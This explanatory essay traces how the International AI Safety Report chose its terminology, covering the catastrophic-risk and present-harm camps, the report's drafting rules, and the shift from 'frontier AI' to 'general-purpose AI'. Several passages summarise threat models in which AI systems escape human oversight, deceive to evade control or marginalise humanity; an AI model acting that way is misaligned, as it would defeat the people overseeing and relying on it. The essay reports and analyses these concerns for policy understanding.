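# How the International AI Safety Report Chose Its Words, 2024–2025

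## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what quarrel over words did it inherit?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Each full edition covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and which techniques might reduce those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Around a hundred experts contribute. About thirty governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an intergovernmental body for economic policy) nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel.

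The report goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement issued on the second day, in effect commissioned it. The countries at the summit had agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", roughly the most capable models of the day, and the UK had asked Bengio to chair it. The scope was to be "narrowly defined". Bengio's team would summarise existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and point out where more research was needed, but would produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

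Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the first edition, that the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The resemblance is loose, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI report's panel advises the Chair and has no vote on the text.

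Bengio's team has published five documents so far:

- May 2024: the Interim Report, under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, with 75 contributing experts. The team delivered it at the AI summit in Seoul.
- 29 January 2025: the 2025 Report, the first full edition and the first under the present title. It had 96 contributing experts, a number that the UK Government, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rounded to 100. The team presented it at the Paris summit that February.
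- October 2025: the First Key Update, a shorter supplement between full editions.
- November 2025: the Second Key Update.
- 3 February 2026: the 2026 Report, the second full edition, with a narrower scope. The office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) put the number of experts at over 100.

Bengio's commission came with a subject and a word for it, "frontier". By November 2023, people who worked on the dangers of AI had been arguing for years about which dangers deserved attention, and much of the argument was about vocabulary.

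### The two camps in 2023

What this report calls the catastrophic-risk camp gives priority to very large harms from more capable AI, while the present-harm camp gives priority to the harm AI already does to people. Both names are shorthand for a range of views, and many researchers hold views from both camps.

The best-known text of the catastrophic-risk camp is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023. The statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and a short statement might make it easier. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is the first signatory and Bengio the second, with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic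 not far below.

The one-sentence statement had no room for an argument. Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who had helped draft it and gather signatures, supplied one in TIME that August. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* starts from the observation that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as their makers intend. It argues that competition rewards companies for releasing systems before testing them properly and for replacing expensive human labour, so AI takes over more and more of a society's productive, managerial and military work. If those systems come to outmatch people at persuasion, planning and invention, and their goals are at odds with humanity's, people could end up marginalised or extinct. On this argument, that could happen without malice on anyone's part, given poor control over what a system pursues and strong commercial reasons to deploy it anyway.

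The present-harm camp's representative text is two months older and responds to a different document. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Bengio signed that letter too. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" criticised large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few firms, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of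 power in a few hands. They wanted a say for the people affected, including migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.

They also objected to the letter's language. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text and shifts responsibility away from companies: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." On this view, a report that adopted the wrong vocabulary would do some damage whatever its findings were.

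On the day the extinction statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. A few weeks later the executive committee of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, issued a statement that more than 250 members of its community signed. The signatories asked policymakers to use existing research and tools, and described their subject as the harmful impacts of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which does not single out frontier systems. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, was among the signatories.

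The camps disagreed less than their exchange of statements suggests, at least about whether present harms matter. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" while also confronting the threat to human existence. Brauner and Chan called the opposition between these concerns a "false dichotomy" and gave the example of an American health system's algorithm. Its designers meant to allocate care by need but measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan saw this as a small instance of the failure they fear on a large scale, in which a system does something other than what its makers intended.

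Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejected the two-camp picture from the opposite direction. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished in part, she called talk of a "schism" between "AI Safety" and "AI ethics" ahistorical, but in the same passage she attributed the fear of rogue AI to fantasies.

The quarrel over words reflects a disagreement about probability. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) described the stereotypes of the two groups in order to challenge them, and concluded that a root difference is how likely each group thinks it is that people will build autonomous agents nobody can control. One group expects this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including how to divide money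 and attention, and whether to presume that someone who warns of rogue AI is acting in good faith. The groups also differ in values, with one leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. A report cannot settle these disagreements through its choice of words, but it can avoid taking a side by accident.

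### "Near-term" and "long-term"

For some years, people usually described the split in terms of time. "Near-term" issues were ones society already faced or soon would, such as data privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. "Long-term" issues would come with far more advanced AI, up to systems that match or exceed human intelligence. The terms also referred to communities, and one author had sorted researchers into "presentists" and "futurists".

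*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that dividing issues into "near-term" and "long-term" worked poorly because the terms combined four separate distinctions: whether the AI in question exists today or would be much more advanced, whether its effects are immediate or distant, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Writers shifted from one distinction to another. One influential careers guide defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how capable the technology is, so the two terms were not opposites.

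If a biased algorithm entrenches inequality for generations, neither label clearly fits, because the technology is current but the damage is long-lasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such questions. They also thought the labels led people to argue past each other. They gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey of experts to show that such AI was not imminent, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive.

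Both camps also had reasons to resent the labels. Bristow and colleagues noted that "near term" is inaccurate, because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle those who work on them as short-sighted. "Long term" flatters the other camp as farsighted but misdescribes its position, since problems of control might do serious harm within a decade. The catastrophic-risk camp's writing supports this. Brauner and Chan cited Hinton's expectation that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years, and remarked that 20 years counts as short in climate policy. To people with such expectations, "long-term" wrongly suggested that the problem could wait.

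The alternatives also had problems. Bristow and colleagues pointed out that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Reserving "ethics" for present harms is also misleading, because concern for future generations is an ethical position too. A drafter looking for neutral terms at the end of 2023 would have found most of the obvious ones already associated with one side, and the project's title included "safety" from the Interim Report onward.

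Some of the people who had studied this trap later worked on the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among its authors Carina Prunkl; Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the same-day reply to the extinction statement; and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who had signed that statement and has since studied the divide. The 2026 team therefore probably knew the vocabulary was contested, but their presence is not evidence of why Bengio's team chose particular words in 2024.

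### Two agendas in one declaration

On the first day at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). (The list attached to the report's commission a day later adds Mexico.) The signatories, which included the United States and China, dealt with the quarrel by giving each side a paragraph.

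The paragraph on present harms comes first. In it, the governments recognised that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed issues that need attention, including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them. The next paragraph begins, "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The governments were concerned there about deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They described understanding these risks as "especially urgent".

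Both agendas are urgent in the text, frontier risks especially, and the commitments later in the text favor frontier risks even more. On fairness, privacy and the other issues, the governments welcomed efforts under way elsewhere. On frontier risks, they adopted their own agenda, which included a shared evidence base, risk-based national policies and a research network on "frontier AI safety". Bengio's commission grew out of this frontier agenda.

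Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue and each states its priorities, but nobody asks how the priorities fit together. They were describing research communities, but the description also suits the Declaration well. They wrote that such an arrangement can hold a coalition together while neglecting problems that fall between the two fields. Those problems are not rare, since they found across 3,550 papers that the two literatures share core concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

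At the AI Safety Summit, participants in two roundtables on the first day used "existential" to describe different dangers. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises both discussions. In the session on loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems escape human oversight, participants concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk" and that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. In another session, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, participants concluded that frontier AI already posed risks amounting to "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

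### Objections to the summit's focus

Many outside organisations thought the balance was wrong before the summit began. On 30 October, the campaign group Connected by Data announced in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) that more than 100 civil-society organisations had written to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, helped to coordinate the letter and published it in full. The letter called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. It also complained that the organisers focused too much on remote "existential risks" of "frontier" systems, which were built by the same corporations that now sought to shape the rules.

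The letter puts both phrases in quotation marks. It treats "frontier" as the industry's word, which would let the companies decide what counted as dangerous if others accepted it. It points instead to cases "in the here and now", such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. The letter does not dismiss future risks outright. It says that tackling today's problems would lay the foundations for managing later ones, which is close to what Brauner and Chan had argued from the other side of the debate.

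The letter came out two days before the Declaration, presumably too late to have shaped its paragraph on fairness. Amnesty International (2023) separately urged governments to keep "alarmist narratives" out of their commitments and to move towards regulation centred on human rights. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a programme on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, offered milder criticism. He did not object to the frontier agenda and welcomed the Declaration as an important step, but his *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) added that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms", many of which fall on vulnerable communities.

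Bengio therefore started from an awkward position. He had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the subject he was commissioned to write about was described with a word that over a hundred organisations had just put in quotation marks. His panel would include nominees of governments as different as those of the United States, China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. His team may have looked for terms no camp could reject, but that is a guess about motive and needs testing against the documents.

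## Who decided what the report would say, and in which words?

The rules for writing the report date from 1 February 2024, three months after the summit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024) sets them out in 33 short paragraphs. They applied to the first two publications, the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. Whether Bengio's team chose terms that no camp could reject depends partly on who had the power to reject anything, and the rules are fairly clear about that.

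The Chair appoints a writing group to draft the text and senior advisers to guide and support the writers. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding, and comments on drafts. A secretariat collates those comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The panel then sees a near-final version.

Under paragraph 17, the Chair makes the final decision on the scope of the report, the membership of the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". The commission had specified frontier AI, but the rules refer only to the systems "determined to be in scope", so Bengio, as Chair, could change which systems the report covered without going back to the governments. He did consult the panel of their nominees. In the foreword to the Interim Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), he thanked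 the panel for early comments that shaped the scope and for later feedback on the full draft.

Under paragraphs 31 to 33, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to consensus when members disagree. If they fail, the Chair decides, so a panel member can argue against a sentence but cannot block it. Members who still object to the near-final version can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. Only Ireland's member did so in the Interim Report.

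The rules limited Bengio's discretion by keeping the commission's ban on policy recommendations and requiring the report to state where experts agree and where and why they don't. The ban affected the wording of the Interim Report, which refers to safety techniques that "developers can employ and regulators can require" but doesn't say that they should. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio suggested at a summit session in February 2026 adding a layer of policy options and their likely consequences, still without recommending any of them.

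It is harder to tell how much the secretariat influenced the report. It was based in the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and included a few staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Besides coordinating edits, it was to advise the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. Such advice can easily affect phrasing. However, Bengio wrote in the forewords to both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report that the UK government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence".

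### What line-by-line approval does to a sentence

The UK government announced the rules in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (2024), which says they draw on the IPCC's practice. But the rules leave out line-by-line approval.

The procedures of the IPCC (2018) distinguish between "acceptance", "adoption" and "approval". Governments accept the long scientific chapters as comprehensive and balanced without going through them line by line. They adopt certain other texts section by section, and approve only the summaries for policymakers line by line. The contrast with the AI report is therefore sharpest for the summaries, which are what most people read, but the AI report also has no equivalent of the governments' formal acceptance of the chapters.

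*The Politics of Approval*, a chapter in a scholarly book on how the IPCC writes about climate change, describes the approval sessions in detail. Staff project the draft onto a screen, delegates raise their countries' flags to speak, and the scientists on the podium judge whether a proposed change still fits the underlying chapter. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, the objecting governments and the authors meet in a smaller group to find a version that everyone can accept.

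Most of the resulting changes swap or reorder words, and only some make the text clearer. During approval of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, which grew from 31 pages to 53, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to insert "unabated", a word that limits a statement to emissions nobody captures. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the statement that human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for instance by dropping "very". In 2014 a group spent three days trying and failing to agree on how to classify countries by income and emissions, and the session deleted four figures and every related paragraph. The authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*.

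The scientists in these sessions can rule that a change misrepresents the evidence, but their authority is limited. In 1995 Saudi Arabia's delegate told the climate scientist Ben Santer that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Bengio's writers worked on the opposite understanding, that their job was to have an independent opinion.

When every government has to agree on a text, a sentence tends to pick up qualifiers, become vague or disappear, and the wording that survives is wording no delegation objected to strongly enough to hold up the session. Governments then find the text harder to disown. Under Bengio's rules, an objection could not block a sentence. A nominee could persuade him to soften a phrase, but he could also leave it unchanged and print the objection at the back of the report. This counts heavily against one version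 of the hypothesis about the report's language, in which thirty governments negotiated until they reached terms that none of them minded.

If the report's terms are ones everybody could accept, Bengio and his writers more likely chose them because they judged this wise than because anyone forced them to. Bengio had to seek consensus before he decided anything, and he presumably wanted the report to be used. The July 2025 version of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list adds that panel members will share and promote the findings in their own countries, which a nominee who found the vocabulary slanted would do poorly.

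The political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall recommended a different division of power in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Experts on a separate UN panel would draft the report and then submit it to a council of 40 states. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, so no government could weaken the text alone. Morse and colleagues accepted the risk that a large enough coalition could rewrite it, because they expected reports with governments' backing to get more publicity and have more effect on policy. Bengio's procedure gives up some of that backing in return for control over the text.

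### Did thirty governments agree the words?

Some of the early publicity suggested that governments would help write the report. The press release of 1 February quotes Bengio as promising that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules issued the same day gave those countries' nominees only a right to comment.

Both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or "any of the governments that have supported its development". The Chair still has ultimate responsibility for the report. Taken literally, the disclaimer means that nobody holds the report's views. This is fairly normal for a synthesis of other people's research, but it means the text can't be cited as something that thirty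 governments agreed.

Governments and experts still overlapped. Many panel members were academics, such as those from Brazil and South Korea, but others were officials. The United States sent someone from its Department of Commerce, and the United Arab Emirates sent someone from the prime minister's office. The British member for the 2025 Report was the chief scientific adviser of the department that published it. Some governments therefore had their own staff reading the drafts and could object through them.

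Ireland's member was the only one of 32 to record a differing view in the Interim Report, but the others did not necessarily agree with everything in it. They may have lacked the time or the instructions to object, or thought a footnote not worth the trouble. It is safe to say only that governments supported the project and nominated people who commented on its drafts.

### Writers and advisers from both camps

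Governments chose the panel, but Bengio picked everyone else, and he picked people who publicly disagreed with one another. The senior advisers to both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report included Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the same-day reply to the extinction statement, and Alondra Nelson, who had signed the statement from the fairness and accountability researchers. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer who works on AI and human rights, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables, were also senior advisers to both reports. The writing group included Deborah Raji, known for audits that exposed racial and gender bias in commercial face-analysis software.

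Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued that machines pursuing badly specified goals could escape human control, worked alongside them. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems act as people intend, advised on the Interim Report before leaving for the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, the first signatory of the extinction statement, joined the advisers for the 2025 Report. The Interim Report's acknowledgements thank Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had published that statement. Many contributors fit neither camp, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas.

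The most famous participants mostly served as advisers. Raji was unusual among those with a known position in the quarrel because she helped draft the text. The drafting group grew from 16 people for the Interim Report to 29 for the 2025 Report. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan, was one of the newcomers. In an interview with Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (2025), Kapoor complained of a "drastic shift" in recent years from evidence-based safety to speculation and existential risk. But Kapoor valued a report by people with "wildly different opinions", because the points on which experts disagree are often the ones that need more work.

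Kapoor led the section on openly released models and argued there for judging them by "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows. Kapoor's example was a class at MIT that had shown how a language model could help someone make a bioweapon, using information that turned out to be on Wikipedia too. According to MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report* page, Tobin South led the two sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. This suggests that much of the vocabulary in each section came from the field it covered, while someone with authority over the whole report had to choose the terms used throughout, such as the name of the subject and the headings for the risks.

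A group this mixed may also have limited what Bengio could write. No adviser had a veto, but the rules gave writers and advisers shared public credit, and any of them could presumably have withdrawn their name. Losing Russell or Nelson over vocabulary would have been embarrassing. That risk might have given Bengio a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that he acted on it, and there is no sign that anyone threatened to leave.

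### Outside reviewers

Bengio wrote in a closing note to the Interim Report that he had "intentionally excluded" private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and had taken input from only a very limited set of civil-society organisations. The acknowledgements list five bodies, all based in the UK, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Safety Institute itself. Despite the exclusion of industry, Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, was Sony's chief technology officer. Bengio conceded that companies did much of the research the report drew on, and called for evidence from companies and civil society for the next edition.

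AI companies could now comment on the text. The 2025 Report lists 14 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. It lists another 19 under civil society, a category broad enough to include the Mozilla Foundation, RAND and the Royal Society. Mozilla had signed the civil-society letter to Sunak, but most of the letter's signatories, including Amnesty International and the trade union federations, are not listed as reviewers.

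### How did the team settle the wording?

No writer or panel member appears to have published an account of how the team chose "general-purpose AI", the three categories of risk or the phrases for disagreement. The IPCC's procedures require it to publish drafts, reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished, so a historian can trace a sentence through its versions. Bengio's rules call for an open process but don't require the team to publish these documents.

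CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an episode of the Washington think tank's AI Policy Podcast, is the nearest thing to an inside account, but it concerns the 2026 Report. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, explained that Mila employed the writers on contract, that the secretariat was responsible only for delivery, and that the writing team decided the content, with Bengio having the final say. Stephen Casper, who had been in the writing group since the Interim Report, added that writers did not have to incorporate feedback from industry or government. He recalled that one very prominent AI organisation was unhappy with a paragraph and "did not succeed in getting us to change it".

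Casper described only one refusal in the interview, without giving a name or the text involved, and didn't say how many requests the writers granted. Casper also mentioned that they had to take in feedback from some of the report's formal "members and advisors", but didn't specify which. If these included the panel, government nominees had more influence in practice than the word "advise" implies.

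## Why does the report say "general-purpose AI" where its commission said "frontier AI"?

On 2 November 2023 the UK Government commissioned a report on "the capabilities and risks of frontier AI". Bengio's team published a first version six months later, but it was about general-purpose AI, with "frontier AI" reduced to a glossary entry.

The title changed first. On 1 February 2024 the UK government announced that it had "re-branded" the project, until then the "State of the Science" report, as the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. It gave no reason, and it still used the old term. In the same press release Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, promised the best research on "the risks and capabilities of frontier AI development". The government introduced the members of the Expert Advisory Panel the same day, so the panel probably had little to do with the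 new title.

By May 2024, the subject had changed from frontier AI to general-purpose AI. The Interim Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, states that it covers only this type of advanced AI. Its glossary records "frontier AI" as a term from the Bletchley summit. The glossary of the 2025 Report, the *International AI Safety Report*, describes it as a term "sometimes used" for very capable AI, which readers can think of as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

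Officials and ministers kept saying "frontier". The government's web page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes it first as a joint effort to understand "frontier AI risks" and, a paragraph later, as a summary of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio's foreword to the 2025 Report is about general-purpose AI, but on the next page the French and British ministers, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, write that "frontier AI remains a field of active scientific inquiry". South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, did use "general purpose AI" in a foreword to the Interim Report. Ministers apparently treated the terms as interchangeable. People who had argued about AI in 2023 were more likely to notice the difference, because each term had a history.

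### Where "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained on Twitter that the British government had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda, and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for a source. The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who writes for a University of Nottingham blog, to search news archives. *Frontier AI* (Nerlich, 2023) traced the phrase back to about 2018. Many of the early examples were Chinese, and most were bland. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" there meant cutting-edge, as in the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s 1955 example about guided missiles.

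So Stilgoe was probably wrong about who coined the phrase, but people at OpenAI did help to give it the meaning it had at Bletchley. That meaning dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI" models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and think-tank researchers. One of them, Jess Whittlestone, had earlier helped to criticize the labels "near-term" and "long-term". *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as very capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Its examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

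Anderljung and colleagues wanted a separate category because they thought ordinary regulation would not work for these models. A dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly, so the developer may not know about it at release. Once the model is in wide use, nobody can reliably stop people from misusing it. It can also spread quickly, and whoever obtains a copy may get around the safeguards. A regulator who waits to see what a model is used for will often be too late. They concluded that governments should step in from the development stage onwards, with safety standards, registration and possibly licences. A special term let them limit these heavy duties to a few very expensive systems. They added that society should also urgently address the risks of current AI.

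"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines frontier models partly by the dangerous capabilities they could have, which is awkward for a scientific review. According to the paper, models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, so the category was largely about the next generation. A team reviewing the risks of "frontier AI" in this sense would have been asking whether some systems were dangerous after selecting them because they might be.

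British officials dropped danger as a criterion for frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, defines the term as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day.

The October 2023 discussion paper had already defined frontier AI as a kind of general-purpose AI. Bengio, Narayanan and Christiano had all commented on the paper before publication, and the Interim Report was clearly written with it to hand. The report's introduction opens with the same sentence, word for word ("We are in the midst of a technological revolution..."), and its glossary entry for foundation models is identical. The Interim Report therefore most likely adopted "general-purpose AI" with the Bletchley definition of frontier AI in view. This makes the change look less like a switch from one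 camp's language to another's and more like a move from a narrower term to the broader one used to define it.

By then "frontier" was well established. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Nerlich, the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce in September to reflect a focus on "Frontier AI", which it explained in terms very close to those of Anderljung and colleagues.

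### What people had against it

Some critics objected to the metaphor. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published by Schneier on Security and Jacobin, recalls the land grabs and gold rushes of American history. It argues that talk of terrain up for grabs has always provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that technology companies have used the image to present themselves as answerable to no law. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) is subtitled "why we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'".

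Although a frontier can suggest a lawless expanse, Anderljung and colleagues used the metaphor to argue for licences and inspections. Nerlich compared the phrase to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can mean pioneering or hint at a threat to human existence. Both senses presumably appeal to a company, since even a warning that its product is dangerously advanced implies that the product is very advanced.

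Stilgoe's complaint, also made in the civil-society letter to Sunak, was about the agenda, and it would apply to any word that focused the summit on the most capable systems. A summit about those systems is not mainly about the ones that police forces, employers and border agencies already use. Nerlich listed the subjects of a fringe event that Stilgoe and others were holding that week, including policing and borders, workers' rights, surveillance and the climate, none of which depends on whether a model is the best in the world.

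Stilgoe's tweet and the civil-society letter came out before the commission, so Bengio's team could have known that the word "frontier" annoyed people. But most of the extended argument against it in print came later. Jacobin's essay came out at the end of February 2024, after the government had changed the report's title.

"Frontier" has practical drawbacks too. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about extreme risks write, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that governance should not focus on those models alone. The most advanced models also change quickly. The Interim Report gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Eight months later, the 2025 Report gave GPT-4o, AlphaFold-3 and Gemini 1.5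 Pro, and Bengio had to add a note about a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, before publication.

Studies take months to carry out and publish, so most of the literature at any time is about models that are no longer at the frontier. A report limited strictly to the frontier would have had little to review. This is a good reason to use the broader term, though nobody on the team gave it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, still uses "frontier AI" for models at the limit of capability, and extends the term to agents and robots built on them. It sets no threshold for size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology advances. It also includes models at the frontier of "specialized domains", which the British discussion paper had excluded as narrow.

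### How "general-purpose AI" came out of European law

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act whose requirements depended on what a system was used for. Systems with a "high-risk" purpose would have to meet safety and documentation requirements. A model with no set purpose would not count as high-risk, so its developer would be effectively exempt, even if other companies built many high-risk products on it.

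Governments tried to close the gap the following year. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* quotes language introduced by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, to cover AI usable "for many different purposes (general purpose AI)". In December of that year, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated decision-making, the member states agreed that the Act should regulate such systems specifically. The Council's draft did not require a general-purpose system to be especially capable. It defined one as a system that its provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", and its other examples include pattern detection, question answering and translation.

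The present-harm camp liked this breadth. In April 2023 Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, urged the EU to treat general-purpose AI as "an expansive category". They warned lawmakers not to limit the term to chatbots and image generators, and wanted it to cover facial recognition, the ready-made models that Amazon and Microsoft rent out, and even the complicated statistical models that a public authority might adapt to allocate welfare benefits. The AI Now Institute, which Kak directs, announced that more than 50 institutions and individuals had signed the brief.

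Gebru, Hanna and colleagues wanted regulation to cover the whole product cycle, including development. They argued that a model may produce hate speech or repeat someone's medical records because of the data its developer trained it on, and that any product another company builds from the model will have the same faults. That company usually cannot inspect the data. If the law applies only to the finished product, the smaller company is liable for the harm while the developer profits. They also objected to a clause in the Council's draft that would have let developers escape their duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions.

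This is very close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed three months later. Both groups thought that regulating uses alone would fail and that governments had to regulate developers too. But they had different harms in mind, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted a small category for a few exceptional models, while Gebru, Hanna and colleagues wanted one large enough to include mundane systems.

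Anderljung and colleagues explained in a footnote that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's use of it. They did not object to the term in principle, and described frontier AI as a narrower class of systems with "general-purpose functionality". In the same month, Maham and Küspert (2023) used the term in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a paper for a German think tank that surveyed worries ranging from a transphobic AI-generated livestream to an agent that someone had told to "destroy humanity".

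By the end of 2023, prominent members of the present-harm camp had adopted "general-purpose AI", and prominent members of the catastrophic-risk camp had decided against it only to prevent a misunderstanding. This is good evidence that neither camp had grounds to reject the term, but it does not show that Bengio's team chose it for that reason.

The term "general-purpose AI" had problems of its own. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the EU's efforts to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The term is also easy to confuse with "artificial general intelligence", and it already had a legal meaning that was still changing. The final Act, adopted in 2024, no longer relied on what the provider intends and defined a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As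 the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, definitions can affect how well a law works and whether it can be enforced, so a scientific report that borrows a legal term and defines it slightly differently may cause trouble. The report's 2025 glossary warns that "systemic risk" means something else in EU law, but it gives no such warning about "general-purpose AI".

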